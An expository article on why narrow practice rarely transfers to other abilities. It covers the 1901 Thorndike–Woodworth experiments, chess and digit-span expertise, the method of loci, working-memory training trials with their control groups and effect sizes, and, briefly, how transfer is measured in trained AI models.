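# Why Narrow Practice Rarely Transfers to Other Abilities: Evidence from People and from Trained AI Systems

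## What transfer means and how it is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect of practice at one task on performance at another. Schools and training courses depend on it, since people rarely practise a skill in the exact conditions where they will later need it. In one of the earliest experiments on transfer, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had one person mark every preposition in printed pages. Over 123 minutes of practice, the time for a batch of this work fell from 907 seconds to 756, and the number of wrongly marked words fell from 16 to 2. Marking other parts of speech took the same person 308 seconds before the practice and 314 seconds afterwards.

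Transfer is a change that training on one task causes in performance on another, untrained task. Transfer is near when the two tasks closely resemble each other, and far when they share little in content, setting or required skill. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) use a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car with an engine much like the old ones as an example of near transfer, and a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment as an example of far transfer. Transfer is negative when training on one task makes performance on another worse. For example, learners of a foreign language carry over the word order of their native language, though Perkins and Salomon think such interference causes trouble mainly in the early stages. They also acknowledge that no absolute line separates transfer from ordinary learning, because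 people always show what they have learned in circumstances slightly different from those in which they learned it.

### Formal discipline and the experiments of 1901

Thorndike and Woodworth's results were relevant to formal discipline, also known as mental discipline, a doctrine that had long shaped school curricula. Its adherents thought of the mind as a set of faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, which the right studies would strengthen for every later use. They thought Latin was worth learning even for a pupil who would never read it after leaving school, and mathematics for the sake of reasoning in general.

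If that were so, practice at one kind of judgment ought to improve other judgments of the same kind. Thorndike and Woodworth chose very similar tasks, because common observation and some preliminary trials had already persuaded them that distant ones did not affect each other. In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye, using three squares of known area for reference. Some of the shapes were rectangles of nearly identical proportions, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. Each person then practised on rectangles of those same proportions for one to two thousand trials, checking the true area after every guess. They then repeated the original test without the checking. The table gives each person's average error after practice as a proportion of the error before, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

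| Person | Practice rectangles, with checking | Test rectangles of the practised shape | Test pieces of other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Be. | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Br. | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| J. W. | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| W. | 0.83 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| E. B. | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Everyone improved at the practice task, and by more than the first column shows, because errors fell fastest in the first twenty or so guesses. Five of the six did better on the practised shape than on other shapes, although the difference for T. is trivial. J. W. and W. made larger errors on the other shapes than they had before practising.

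Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from results like these that practice on one task improves another only when the two share identical elements, meaning particular ideas, habits or associations that a person acquires in practice and can use again in the test. Someone who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that memory to judge the area of a triangle. Be., the exception in the table, had discovered a constant error in one direction and learned to correct for it, which works for circles as well as rectangles. If practice had strengthened a general ability to judge areas, everyone should have improved, but not everyone did.

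They found abrupt changes in accuracy between similar sizes even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for pieces of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for pieces of 42. With ten judgments of each size, chance could explain one such gap, but in four of the six series of judgments they analysed, the gaps were too many or too large for chance. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

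The word-marking experiments gave more mixed results than the preposition case alone would suggest. One subject, W., practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes and cut the time from 617 seconds to 431 and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W. was barely faster (40 minutes 55 seconds against 42 minutes 36) and made 50 errors instead of 15. But after T. practised mainly on words containing the letter e, T.'s time for words containing other letter combinations fell by 17 per cent, slightly more than for the practised task, while errors rose from 4 to 9. In general, speed carried over more readily than accuracy, which Thorndike and Woodworth suggested may be because both tasks used the same habits of eye movement. They also warned against taking individual records too seriously, since the pages used before and after practice often differed in difficulty. The data are good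 evidence that improvement does not spread evenly across tasks with the same name, but they give little support to the claim that it never spreads.

The identical-elements theory also has a weakness, because Thorndike and Woodworth picked out the shared elements after seeing the results, and with some ingenuity one can find a shared element behind any transfer. They more or less conceded this, calling their experiments rough and asking for new ones that would detect exactly which elements training had changed. Later computational theories try to list the elements in advance. Thorndike and Woodworth also measured only how well people performed a second task, not how fast they could learn it. Training might leave performance on that task unchanged and still help people learn it faster.

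Perkins and Salomon report that in 1923 Thorndike compared pupils who had studied Latin with pupils who had not, and found that the Latin pupils did no better in their other subjects. The pupils were not assigned to Latin at random, but abler pupils were probably more likely to take it, which should have made Latin look more helpful than it was.

### How far is far?

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed a century of inconclusive argument about far transfer on researchers' failure to specify which kind of distance they had in mind. They proposed nine dimensions. Three concern the content of what transfers:

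- the learned skill, which may be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle
- the performance change, which may be in speed, in accuracy or in the choice of approach
- the memory demands, meaning whether the person need only carry out the skill or must also recall it and recognise that it applies

The other six dimensions concern the context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time elapsed, function (such as academic or practical), social setting, and modality (such as writing or speech). *Transfer*, a review for teachers of biology, applies these six to a student who learns basic genetics in a course and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. This transfer is near on some dimensions and far on others. The knowledge is nearly the same, little time has passed, and the student learned alone and is explaining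 alone. But the student is now at a family gathering instead of in a classroom, the purpose is to discuss a real child instead of to complete coursework, and the student is talking instead of reading and answering exam questions.

Under this scheme, the 1901 preposition test was near in every aspect of context. It used the same kind of page, the same purpose and the same pencil-and-paper task, but nothing carried over. W.'s results with verbs show why performance change needs its own dimension, since a researcher who recorded only times would have reported a small gain.

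None of this sets a threshold at which transfer becomes far. Perkins and Salomon call near and far "intuitive notions that resist precise codification", and the biology review treats them as ends of a continuum. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reply that most cases are easy to classify in practice. They use the example of the n-back, a test in which a person watches a stream of items and reports whether the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. They write that everybody agrees that improvement on a 3-back after practice on a 2-back is near transfer, and that improvement on an IQ test would be far transfer.

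Results that fall between those two are hard to classify. Many training programmes exercise working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. Suppose that people who trained on one working memory task do better on a broad set of different working memory tests. Gobet and Sala mention a graded scheme in which gains on different memory tasks are "less near" transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of training studies with older adults, counts comprehensive working memory tests as measures of far transfer, though its author knew of no official method for deciding. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same result shows far transfer, so a claim of far transfer means little unless the reader knows which test the researchers used.

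Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala think researchers can settle whether different kinds of training differ in their far transfer effects by checking whether results vary between studies more than they would by chance.

### Why correlated abilities do not imply transfer

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and according to *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, this holds for cognitive tests of virtually all sorts. This correlation does not show that improving one ability will improve the rest. As Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out, two abilities can go together because the same people were born with a capacity for both.

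A simple factor model makes the point precisely. Put every test on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). A person's score on test $j$ is then

$$X_j = \lambda_j G + S_j$$

where $G$ is the person's standing on the general factor, a statistical summary of the fact that scores on different tests are positively correlated. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that factor in test $j$, and $S_j$ is the part specific to the test, including luck on the day. If the specific parts are unrelated to $G$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

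Suppose a digit-span test, in which people repeat back a string of digits, has a loading of 0.7 on $G$, and a reasoning test has a loading of 0.8. The two correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is high for psychological tests. Someone with $G$ = 0.5 and specific parts of 0.10 for span and −0.10 for reasoning would score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.45 on span and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.30 on reasoning. Suppose this person then practises digit span for some weeks and learns a good way of grouping digits, which adds 1.5 to the specific part of the span score and nothing to $G$. The span score rises to 1.95, and the reasoning score stays at 0.30.

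If the same gain in span had come from a rise in $G$, $G$ would have risen by 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, and the reasoning score by about 1.7. The span score would be the same in both cases, so only the untrained reasoning test can distinguish them. The correlation between the tests doesn't help, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. If everybody practised span and gained the same 1.5 points, the two tests would still correlate at 0.56. For the same reason, Thorndike and Woodworth were wrong to think that a missing correlation rules out transfer, since practice that raised everyone equally on both tests would not change the correlation. The model can include near transfer if similar tests share some of their specific parts. For example, a way of grouping digits might help a little with strings of letters.

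Any one test measures both a general ability and skills specific to that test, so Gobet and Sala recommend using several tests of each ability. Researchers can then see whether training has improved the underlying ability or only the score on one test. *Training executive functions using an adaptive procedure over 21 days* reports an experiment of this kind. Participants trained on tasks of working memory, impulse control and mental flexibility, and the researchers assessed the same abilities with tasks built differently, so that routines specific to the training games would not help. Participants got better at the tasks they had practised, but the abilities those tasks were supposed to draw on did not improve.

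Even if the people who gained most on the trained task also gained most on an untrained one, this doesn't show that the first gain produced the second. Someone who slept badly before the first session and well before the last will seem to gain on both tests, even if the training had no effect. *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* (Moreau, Kirk and Waldie, 2016) lists misreadings of correlated gains as one of the seven flaws.

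### Control groups and effect sizes

The basic design has changed little since 1901. Researchers test people on the outcome of interest (the pretest), train them on something else, and test them again (the posttest). But people usually do better the second time even without the training. Thorndike and Woodworth checked for this by giving three of their word-marking tests twice to eight people who did no training in between. Those eight took 5 to 14 per cent less time the second time, though they also missed more words. *Evaluating the relationship between change in performance on training tasks* also reports practice effects in both trained and control groups, and warns that an effect size based on the trained group alone may be considerably inflated.

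Those eight people were what researchers now call a passive control group, one that takes both tests and does nothing in between. Such a group corrects for the effect of taking the test twice, but not for expectation. People who have spent weeks on a programme they believe will sharpen their minds may try harder at the posttest. An active control group does a different but equally engaging activity for the same period. Gobet and Sala's strict standard requires this activity to be mentally demanding, to lead participants to expect a benefit, and to differ from the training only in the ingredient under test. For working memory training, they suggest a visual search task that gets harder as the person improves. Filling in questionnaires would not meet the standard, although some published studies have counted it as an active control.

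Researchers dispute how much the choice of control group matters. Au and colleagues compared the two kinds across many studies and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far outcomes. They estimate that expectation and similar influences add nothing detectable to far-transfer results in video-game training and at most 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations in working memory training, which is small, though most of the effects being studied are also small.

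To compare studies that use different tests, researchers express the difference between groups in standard deviations. A common version is Hedges' *g*:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right) \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the trained and control groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $SD$ is the pooled within-group standard deviation. The term in brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to slightly overestimate the difference.

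Suppose three groups of 20 people all average 50 points on a reasoning pretest. One group then trains its working memory, one does visual search (the active control) and one does nothing (the passive control). At the posttest they average 56, 55 and 53, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The working memory group has improved by 6 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, but that is only 3 points more than the passive control. The small-sample correction is 1 − 3/151 = 0.98, so *g* = 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.29. Compared with the active control, *g* is 0.10. In this invented example, 3 of the 6 points came from taking the test twice, 2 from doing something demanding in between, and at most 1 from the working memory training itself.

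Even that last point could be luck, because with 20 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a *g* of 0.29 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Moreau and colleagues criticise typical training studies for the same problem but understate it. They write that two groups of 20 can detect an effect of about 0.5 with 80 per cent probability, but the standard calculation for a two-sided test shows that the effect would have to be about 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.5 with that probability takes about 64 people per group. Random assignment does not solve this, because small groups from the same population can differ noticeably before training begins.

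### Training and testing AI models

Similar questions arise for AI models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A language model first goes through pretraining, which is broad training on very large amounts of text. Developers may then apply fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour. The base model is the model before the further training under study. To measure transfer, researchers give the base model and the further-trained model the same tests on tasks left out of the further training. Testing a model need not change its parameters, so retest effects need not arise. It is harder to be sure that a task is untrained, because the pretraining text may have contained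 many examples of it.

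## Case studies of extreme practice and comparisons of experts with novices

Most people can repeat back about seven random digits after hearing them once, and psychologists long treated that limit as a fixed property of human memory. Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, practised until he could repeat about 80. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon first described the case in a short 1980 paper. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives a longer account, in which Faloon appears as S.F.

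### The digit-span participant

S.F. started with average memory and average intelligence for a college student, and Ericsson remembers him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as thoroughly typical of the university. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for more than two years, and spent over 250 hours in the laboratory. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second. The next string was one digit longer if S.F. repeated them in the right order and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each attempt he described what he had been thinking.

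For the first four days, S.F. repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his span jumped by four standard deviations because he had started hearing groups of digits as running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-world-record time for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that could not be times, so 896 became 89.6, the age of a very old man. After about 100 sessions he was coding 95 per cent of the digits he heard.

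Running times alone would not have taken S.F. much past 18 digits, since he could keep only three or four of the times in order. He therefore decided in advance how to divide up a string, for example into two groups of four digits, then two groups of three, then a last few digits that he repeated to himself. Each group had a place in the plan, and he used that place to recall it. Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a retrieval structure. By the time he reached 80 digits, S.F. was arranging 22 groups into larger groups, and those into larger groups still. Another participant learned in about a hundred hours of practice to turn digits into dates and times of day (9365342 was 3.42 p.m. on 3 September 1965), but she never made such a plan. She kept pace with S.F. up to about 18 digits and then stopped improving.

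Chase and Ericsson tested their explanation by trying to make S.F. fail. In one session they gave him strings that contained no running times and no easy patterns. At first his span fell almost to its original level. Then he found workarounds, such as remembering 564 as 5:64, or a 6:04 mile, and he averaged 12.7 digits for the session, compared with 15.9 over the previous four days. A few days later they gave him only running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

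After three months of practice, they tested him on consonants instead of digits. His span was about 6, no better than an untrained person's. Chase and Ericsson give no consonant score from before the practice, but a score of 6 leaves little room for any gain. Consonants can't be coded as running times, and the retrieval structure seemed to work well only for the kinds of code he had practised storing in it.

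Even with digits, S.F.'s skill depended on how fast he heard them. When the experimenters read three digits per second, he had no time to code them, and his span dropped to 8 or 9. It stayed there for over a year and a half, although he eventually managed about 11 at a still faster rate. But after six months of practice on spoken digits, he could memorise a printed grid of 50 digits at least as fast as two famous memory experts. This is near transfer, and it makes sense because a grid gave him time to use the same coding.

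In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues report that Chao Lu, who set a Guinness World Record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, had an ordinary digit span. He had learned to memorise digits at his own pace, which a digit-span test does not allow.

S.F.'s record is good evidence about mechanism, because Chase and Ericsson could predict which strings he would fail to recall and then check. It also shows that someone with an average memory can increase their span more than tenfold. But it doesn't show how often practice would have this result. S.F. knew hundreds of running times before he started and was willing to come back for two years. Another of Chase and Ericsson's participants never found a code and quit after a couple of weeks. A second runner, whom they taught S.F.'s system, was slightly ahead of S.F.'s pace after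 75 hours. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people of average span whom researchers trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits. Others can therefore learn the method, but these volunteers were too few, and their instruction too varied, to establish a success rate.

A single case also cannot show how long gains usually last. Chase and Ericsson mention a group of kindergarten children in 1925 who raised their average digit span from 4.3 to 6.4 over 78 days of practice and lost all of the gain within five months.

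### Memory for chess positions

Chase and Ericsson deliberately chose a beginner because nobody knows how people who are already experts compared with others before they started practicing. Most research on expertise, including the work on chess, has this problem, but it can still show what experts have learned.

In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could replace nearly all the pieces, while a novice could place three or four. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave the same task, with a five-second view, to three players ranging from novice to master. They also had the players copy a position that stayed in sight. They recorded when the players glanced back at the board and when they paused between pieces. The players tended to place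 pieces in quick bursts, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be a single unit in memory, or "chunk".

According to chunking theory, a chess master has learned tens of thousands of chunks, which are groups of pieces that often occur together, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Short-term memory holds only a few items for novices and masters alike, but a master's items are bigger. If both can hold four items, a novice who sees single pieces will recall 4 pieces, and a master whose chunks average five pieces will recall 20. Players also recall a position less well when experimenters show its mirror image, which suggests that a chunk records particular pieces on particular squares.

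If this is right, masters should lose most of their advantage in recall when the pieces are placed at random. Gobet and Simon pooled 13 chess studies and found that strong players keep a modest lead on random boards. Chase and Simon had earlier reported that masters lost their entire advantage, but they tested only three players and could easily have missed a small difference. Some papers still repeat the earlier result. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems*, for example, describes masters and weaker players as equally poor at recalling random boards.

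Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended the comparison of experts and novices to music, computer programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled random material from their field better than novices did in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. At 0.29, expertise accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in recall. Musicians had the largest advantage (a correlation of 0.69), probably because their material was not very random. In some of the music experiments, people had to remember five notes, each in one of only nine positions, so familiar patterns must have come up often.

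Chunking theory predicts a small advantage of this kind, because a shuffled board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a master knows more groups. The advantage is harder to explain if masters remember a position only as a whole, or by a description such as "an Italian opening", since a shuffled board has no opening to name. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* slightly complicates this explanation, reporting that bridge experts recalled disordered hands better than laypeople did but were no better at recognising them.

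The original theory was wrong in one respect, its claim that masters keep their chunks in short-term memory. If they did, a distracting task straight after seeing the board should erase most of the chunks, and a second board should displace the first. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites experiments in which distraction had little effect and masters recalled several boards shown in succession. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the 1973 study and confirmed that pauses of about two seconds mark the boundaries between chunks, but its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

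Gobet and Simon's template theory accounts for both findings. Chunks that a player meets often grow into templates, which are larger patterns in long-term memory with a fixed core and open slots. A master who recognises a common type of position retrieves the core at once and only has to fill in details, such as where a bishop stands. Like S.F.'s retrieval structure, a template lets long-term memory hold information that short-term memory could not. In both cases the stored patterns are specific to one kind of material.

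### Training in the method of loci

Competitors at the World Memory Championships, often called memory athletes, can memorise 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake, according to *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*. Most credit the method of loci, in which a person imagines walking a familiar route and pictures each item at a landmark along the way. To recall the list, the person imagines walking the route again.

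In 2017, Dresler and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could learn to do this. They divided 51 people without memory training into three groups. One practised the method of loci for six weeks, one trained its working memory, and one did nothing (Goldman, 2017, *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*). The loci group practised for half an hour a day and went from recalling 27 of 72 words to more than 60 (British Neuroscience Association, *How to super-size your memory*). Four months later, they still recalled about two dozen more words than at the start (VICE, *How to Remember Everything*). Neither of the other groups improved as much.

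However, the loci group had practised on lists of random words, and the main test was another such list. Participants also had to recognise the order in which words had appeared, another task the method is designed for. They took a reasoning test before the training, but the researchers used it to balance the groups, not to look for improvement. The experiment shows that the technique can be taught, but not whether it helps with anything else. Memory athletes themselves don't think it does, and Shirer, one of the researchers, told Goldman that they "lose their car keys as frequently as you and I do".

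Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects*, did test people on tasks they had not practised. They compared 50 people who learned the method of loci with 48 who had no training and 50 who practised the dual n-back, a version of the n-back with two streams of items at once. The loci group's digit span rose from 9.62 to 9.98, and the untrained group's rose from 9.50 to 9.67. Li and colleagues count this as transfer because only the loci group's rise was statistically significant. But that does not show that the two groups' gains differed, and the loci group gained just 0.19 of a digit more than the untrained group, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The loci group did not improve significantly on the n-back, or in response speed on a test of memory for the positions of objects.

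The training may have been too weak to test transfer properly, since the loci group did not improve significantly more than the others on concrete words. Across studies, the technique does help people recall lists in order, the task it is designed for. Ondřej (2025), in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, estimates an advantage of 0.88 standard deviations over plain rehearsal, but rates the evidence as low or very low in quality. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images also improved their short-term memory, but the improvement generalised only to a limited extent.

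### Selection and persistence

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Stronger players also tend to outscore weaker ones, including on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems that need little prior knowledge. Sala and Gobet also cite evidence that conservatory-level musicians did better than novices on a standard test of fluid intelligence. People who play action video games often outperform non-players too, particularly on tests of attention.

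These gaps could arise even if chess, music and games did nothing for general ability. Suppose 200 children join a chess club, 100 from the upper half of the ability range and 100 from the lower half. If ability follows a normal distribution, the upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below. Five years later, 60 of the abler children still play, but only 30 of the others do. If ability made no further difference within each half, the 90 who stayed average

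$$0.8 \times \frac{60 - 30}{90} = 0.27$$

and the 110 who left average

$$0.8 \times \frac{40 - 70}{110} = -0.22$$

The players are now about half a standard deviation ahead, although chess has not changed anyone's ability. The whole gap arises because abler children were more likely to keep playing, and it would be wider if they were also more likely to join. Those who stay also build up more hours of play, so ability will correlate with practice. Higher scores among people who have practised longer therefore do not show that practice raised their scores.

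Testing people before and after training accounts for differences that existed at the start, but not for differences between those who finish and those who drop out. Trainee London taxi drivers who learned the city showed more growth in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, than trainees who failed to complete the course. *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes* contrasts this result with an experiment in which healthy young adults got better at navigation or verbal memory without any measurable change in brain structure. The taxi drivers trained for far longer, so the contrast does not show whether training caused the growth. But people who complete a hard course may well differ from those who drop out in ways that the first test misses.

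Random assignment controls for selection, provided that researchers track the people who drop out. In trials that compared children assigned to chess or music lessons with an active control group, the children assigned to lessons gained barely more in intelligence. Sala (2017), in *Once Upon a Time There Was Far Transfer*, pooled studies of chess, music, working memory, video-game and exercise-game training and concluded that none had a meaningful effect on untrained skills.

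Comparing twins can also test the effects of years of practice, whereas a typical trial lasts weeks or months. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so if music practice raises intelligence, the twin who practised more should score higher on intelligence tests. Mosing, Madison, Pedersen and Ullén compared such twins in 2016 and found no such advantage. Twins who practise different amounts may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that more intelligent people are more likely to practise music much better than the idea that practice makes them more intelligent.

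Selection and training can both contribute to the gap between memory athletes and other people. In Dresler and colleagues' study, 17 athletes recalled nearly 71 of 72 words, while untrained people of similar age and intelligence, some of them members of a high-IQ society, recalled about 40. The ordinary volunteers in the loci group had recalled only 27 before their training. Comparing the athletes with those volunteers would have given a gap of 44 words, of which about 13 already separated the two untrained groups. The 13-word difference is rough, because each group had only 16 or 17 people. But six weeks of practice added more than 30 words to the volunteers' scores, so most of the athletes' advantage at memorising words probably comes from training.

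## Randomised trials of memory and brain training

Randomised trials avoid the selection effects that confound comparisons of experts with novices. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported the trial that set off most of the modern debate. Young adults who practised one demanding memory task for a few weeks reportedly got better at reasoning problems they had not practised, and those who trained for longer gained more. Nearly every earlier attempt to raise fluid intelligence had failed, so other laboratories soon tried to repeat the result.

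### The dual n-back and the 2008 result

In the dual n-back, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. A new square and letter follow every three seconds. The person presses one key if the square is where it was *n* steps earlier, another if the letter is the same as *n* steps earlier, and both if both match. Here is a short run with *n* = 2:

| Step | Position of square | Letter | Correct response |
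|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | C | None |
| 2 | Middle right | K | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Square key |
| 4 | Bottom left | K | Letter key |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both keys |
| 6 | Top right | R | None |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the R repeats the letter from one step earlier, not two. To answer correctly, the person has to remember the last two letters in order, drop the older one when a new one appears, and do the same for the squares. After each block of twenty-odd steps, the program raises *n* if the person does well and lowers it if they struggle, so the task stays hard.

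Jaeggi and colleagues' participants practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, a total of three to eight hours. The control groups were given no task. Everyone took a matrix reasoning test before and after this period, which involved working out which pattern belonged in the empty space of a grid. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores at the posttest and 17 per cent in digit span.

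The most detailed criticism came from Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. They pointed out that the headline result combined four separate experiments, with only 7, 8 or 11 people in each group. The 8-day groups took one matrix test and the rest took another, on which the 19-day groups had 20 minutes and the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. When the experiments were analysed separately, transfer appeared in the 17-day and 19-day experiments but not in the 8-day and 12-day ones. This fits the idea that longer training works better, but with such small groups and different tests, the pattern could easily be chance.

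Jaeggi's doctoral dissertation reports further tests from the 19-day experiment. The trained group improved more than the controls on a test of ignoring distracting words and on one of delayed recall, did worse on a test of copying symbols at speed, and showed no transfer on four others. The reasoning result alone makes the effect look more consistent than it was.

In 2010 Jaeggi's group ran a larger experiment in which all participants took both matrix tests. On one, the 25 people who trained on the dual n-back gained 0.98 standard deviations and the 43 untrained controls gained 0.10. On the other, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two tests are supposed to measure the same ability, so if that ability had risen by close to 0.9 standard deviations, scores on both should have risen by a similar amount.

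### The attempt to repeat it

Redick and colleagues then ran their own trial. Of the 73 young adults they analysed, 24 did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 did 20 sessions of visual search, and 20 did no training. Each session took 30 to 40 minutes, for a total of 10 to 13 hours. In the visual search task, people had half a second to find a letter F among similar shapes and report which way it faced, and the number of shapes grew as they improved. Visual search makes a good active control because earlier research on more than 500 people had found no relation between it and working memory.

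Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training. Eight measured fluid intelligence and included verbal and number problems as well as matrices. The others covered multitasking, working memory, general knowledge and vocabulary, and the speed of simple comparisons.

The dual n-back group got much better at the dual n-back, with their average *n* rising from 2.3 in the first session to 4.1 in the last. But the three groups' improvement did not differ significantly on any of the 17 tests. Splitting the dual n-back group into those who had improved most and least at the task did not change this result. The training did not transfer even to two other working memory tests, in which people recalled the positions of squares or the last few letters of a sequence.

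The trial has some flaws. Redick and colleagues first tried to match the groups on multitasking scores, then had to replace people who dropped out, and assigned only a later batch at random. Three of the reasoning tests were so short that many people scored near the maximum before they started training. The claimed chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, more than 99 per cent, is also too high. With groups of this size and a correlation of 0.53 between repeated tests, the trial could reliably detect a difference in gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on any one test. It would probably have detected an advantage like the one in the better of the two 2010 results, but could easily have missed one of 0.3. The absence of a pattern across eight reasoning tests is more persuasive than the result on any single test.

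Another laboratory found the same result. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared three groups of young adults: one did 20 sessions of dual n-back, one did 20 sessions of tracking objects on a screen, and one did no training. Both trained groups kept their gains on the practised task for at least six months, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any other test.

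### Expectation effects

After the last session, Redick and colleagues asked participants whether the study had changed how they went about their daily activities. Ten of 23 people in the dual n-back group said yes, compared with 5 of 49 in the other two groups combined. One said it had helped with memorising orders at work. Some of them were probably mistaken, since the dual n-back group's test scores had improved no more than the other groups' scores. But Redick and colleagues did not observe participants' daily lives, so they could not rule out a real change. Judged by self-reports alone, the training would have appeared to work.

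In 2016, Foroughi and colleagues tested whether expectation also raises scores on the tests themselves. They recruited people with two adverts, one promising brain training and cognitive enhancement and the other suggesting no benefit. Both groups then followed the same procedure, which was two fluid intelligence tests, one hour of training, and two more tests the next day (Bownds, 2016, *placebo effects in brain training*). The researchers who met the participants did not know which advert each person had answered. The New Statesman (2016) reported that people who had answered the enhancement advert gained 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others gained nothing.

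IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so that gain is between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation. It is as large as many effects that researchers have credited to weeks of training in trials, but an hour of training is very unlikely to have produced it. If Foroughi and colleagues had compared the people who answered the enhancement advert with the others and treated the others as untrained, they would have concluded that an hour of brain training raises intelligence.

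However, participants chose which advert to answer. Those drawn to cognitive enhancement may have been more eager to do well the second time, regardless of what the advert led them to expect. They may also have been more likely to believe that intelligence can change, although a later experiment, *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, concluded that this belief does not explain placebo effects in working memory training. The groups were also small, with about 25 people each. Gobet and Sala's smaller estimate, drawn from many trials, is a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

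Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, addressed self-selection by giving people positive or negative expectations before either working memory training or a control activity. People with positive expectations gained more in either activity. But the working memory training also produced larger gains than the control activity, so expectation did not explain all of the gains. Jaeggi was one of the researchers, and the result is among the better evidence for her side of the argument.

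Redick and colleagues' active control did not fully equalise expectations. The two trained groups reported similar effort and enjoyment, but the dual n-back group was more likely to believe that its memory and intelligence had improved. This imbalance should have made transfer easier to find, so it cannot explain why the researchers found none.

A control group can also mislead when its scores fall. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training* describes Redick's re-examination of several trials that had reported gains in fluid intelligence. In those trials, the result was significant because the control group's scores had fallen. Suppose a trained group scores 20 both before and after training, while the controls go from 20 to 17. The analysis will show a training advantage of 3 points, though nobody has improved. Unless there is some reason for people to lose reasoning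 ability over a few weeks, the drop is more likely due to luck or boredom.

### Longer training, larger samples and closer tasks

The COGITO study in Berlin is the best test of whether ten hours of practice at a single task is too little to produce transfer. In it, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 and 103 aged 65 to 80 practised twelve tasks for about an hour a day on around 100 days. Three tasks used working memory, three involved remembering word lists, word-number pairs and the positions of objects, and six required quick, simple judgments. The comparison groups were 44 younger and 39 older people of similar education and starting ability, who took the same long series of tests before and after the training period but did not train.

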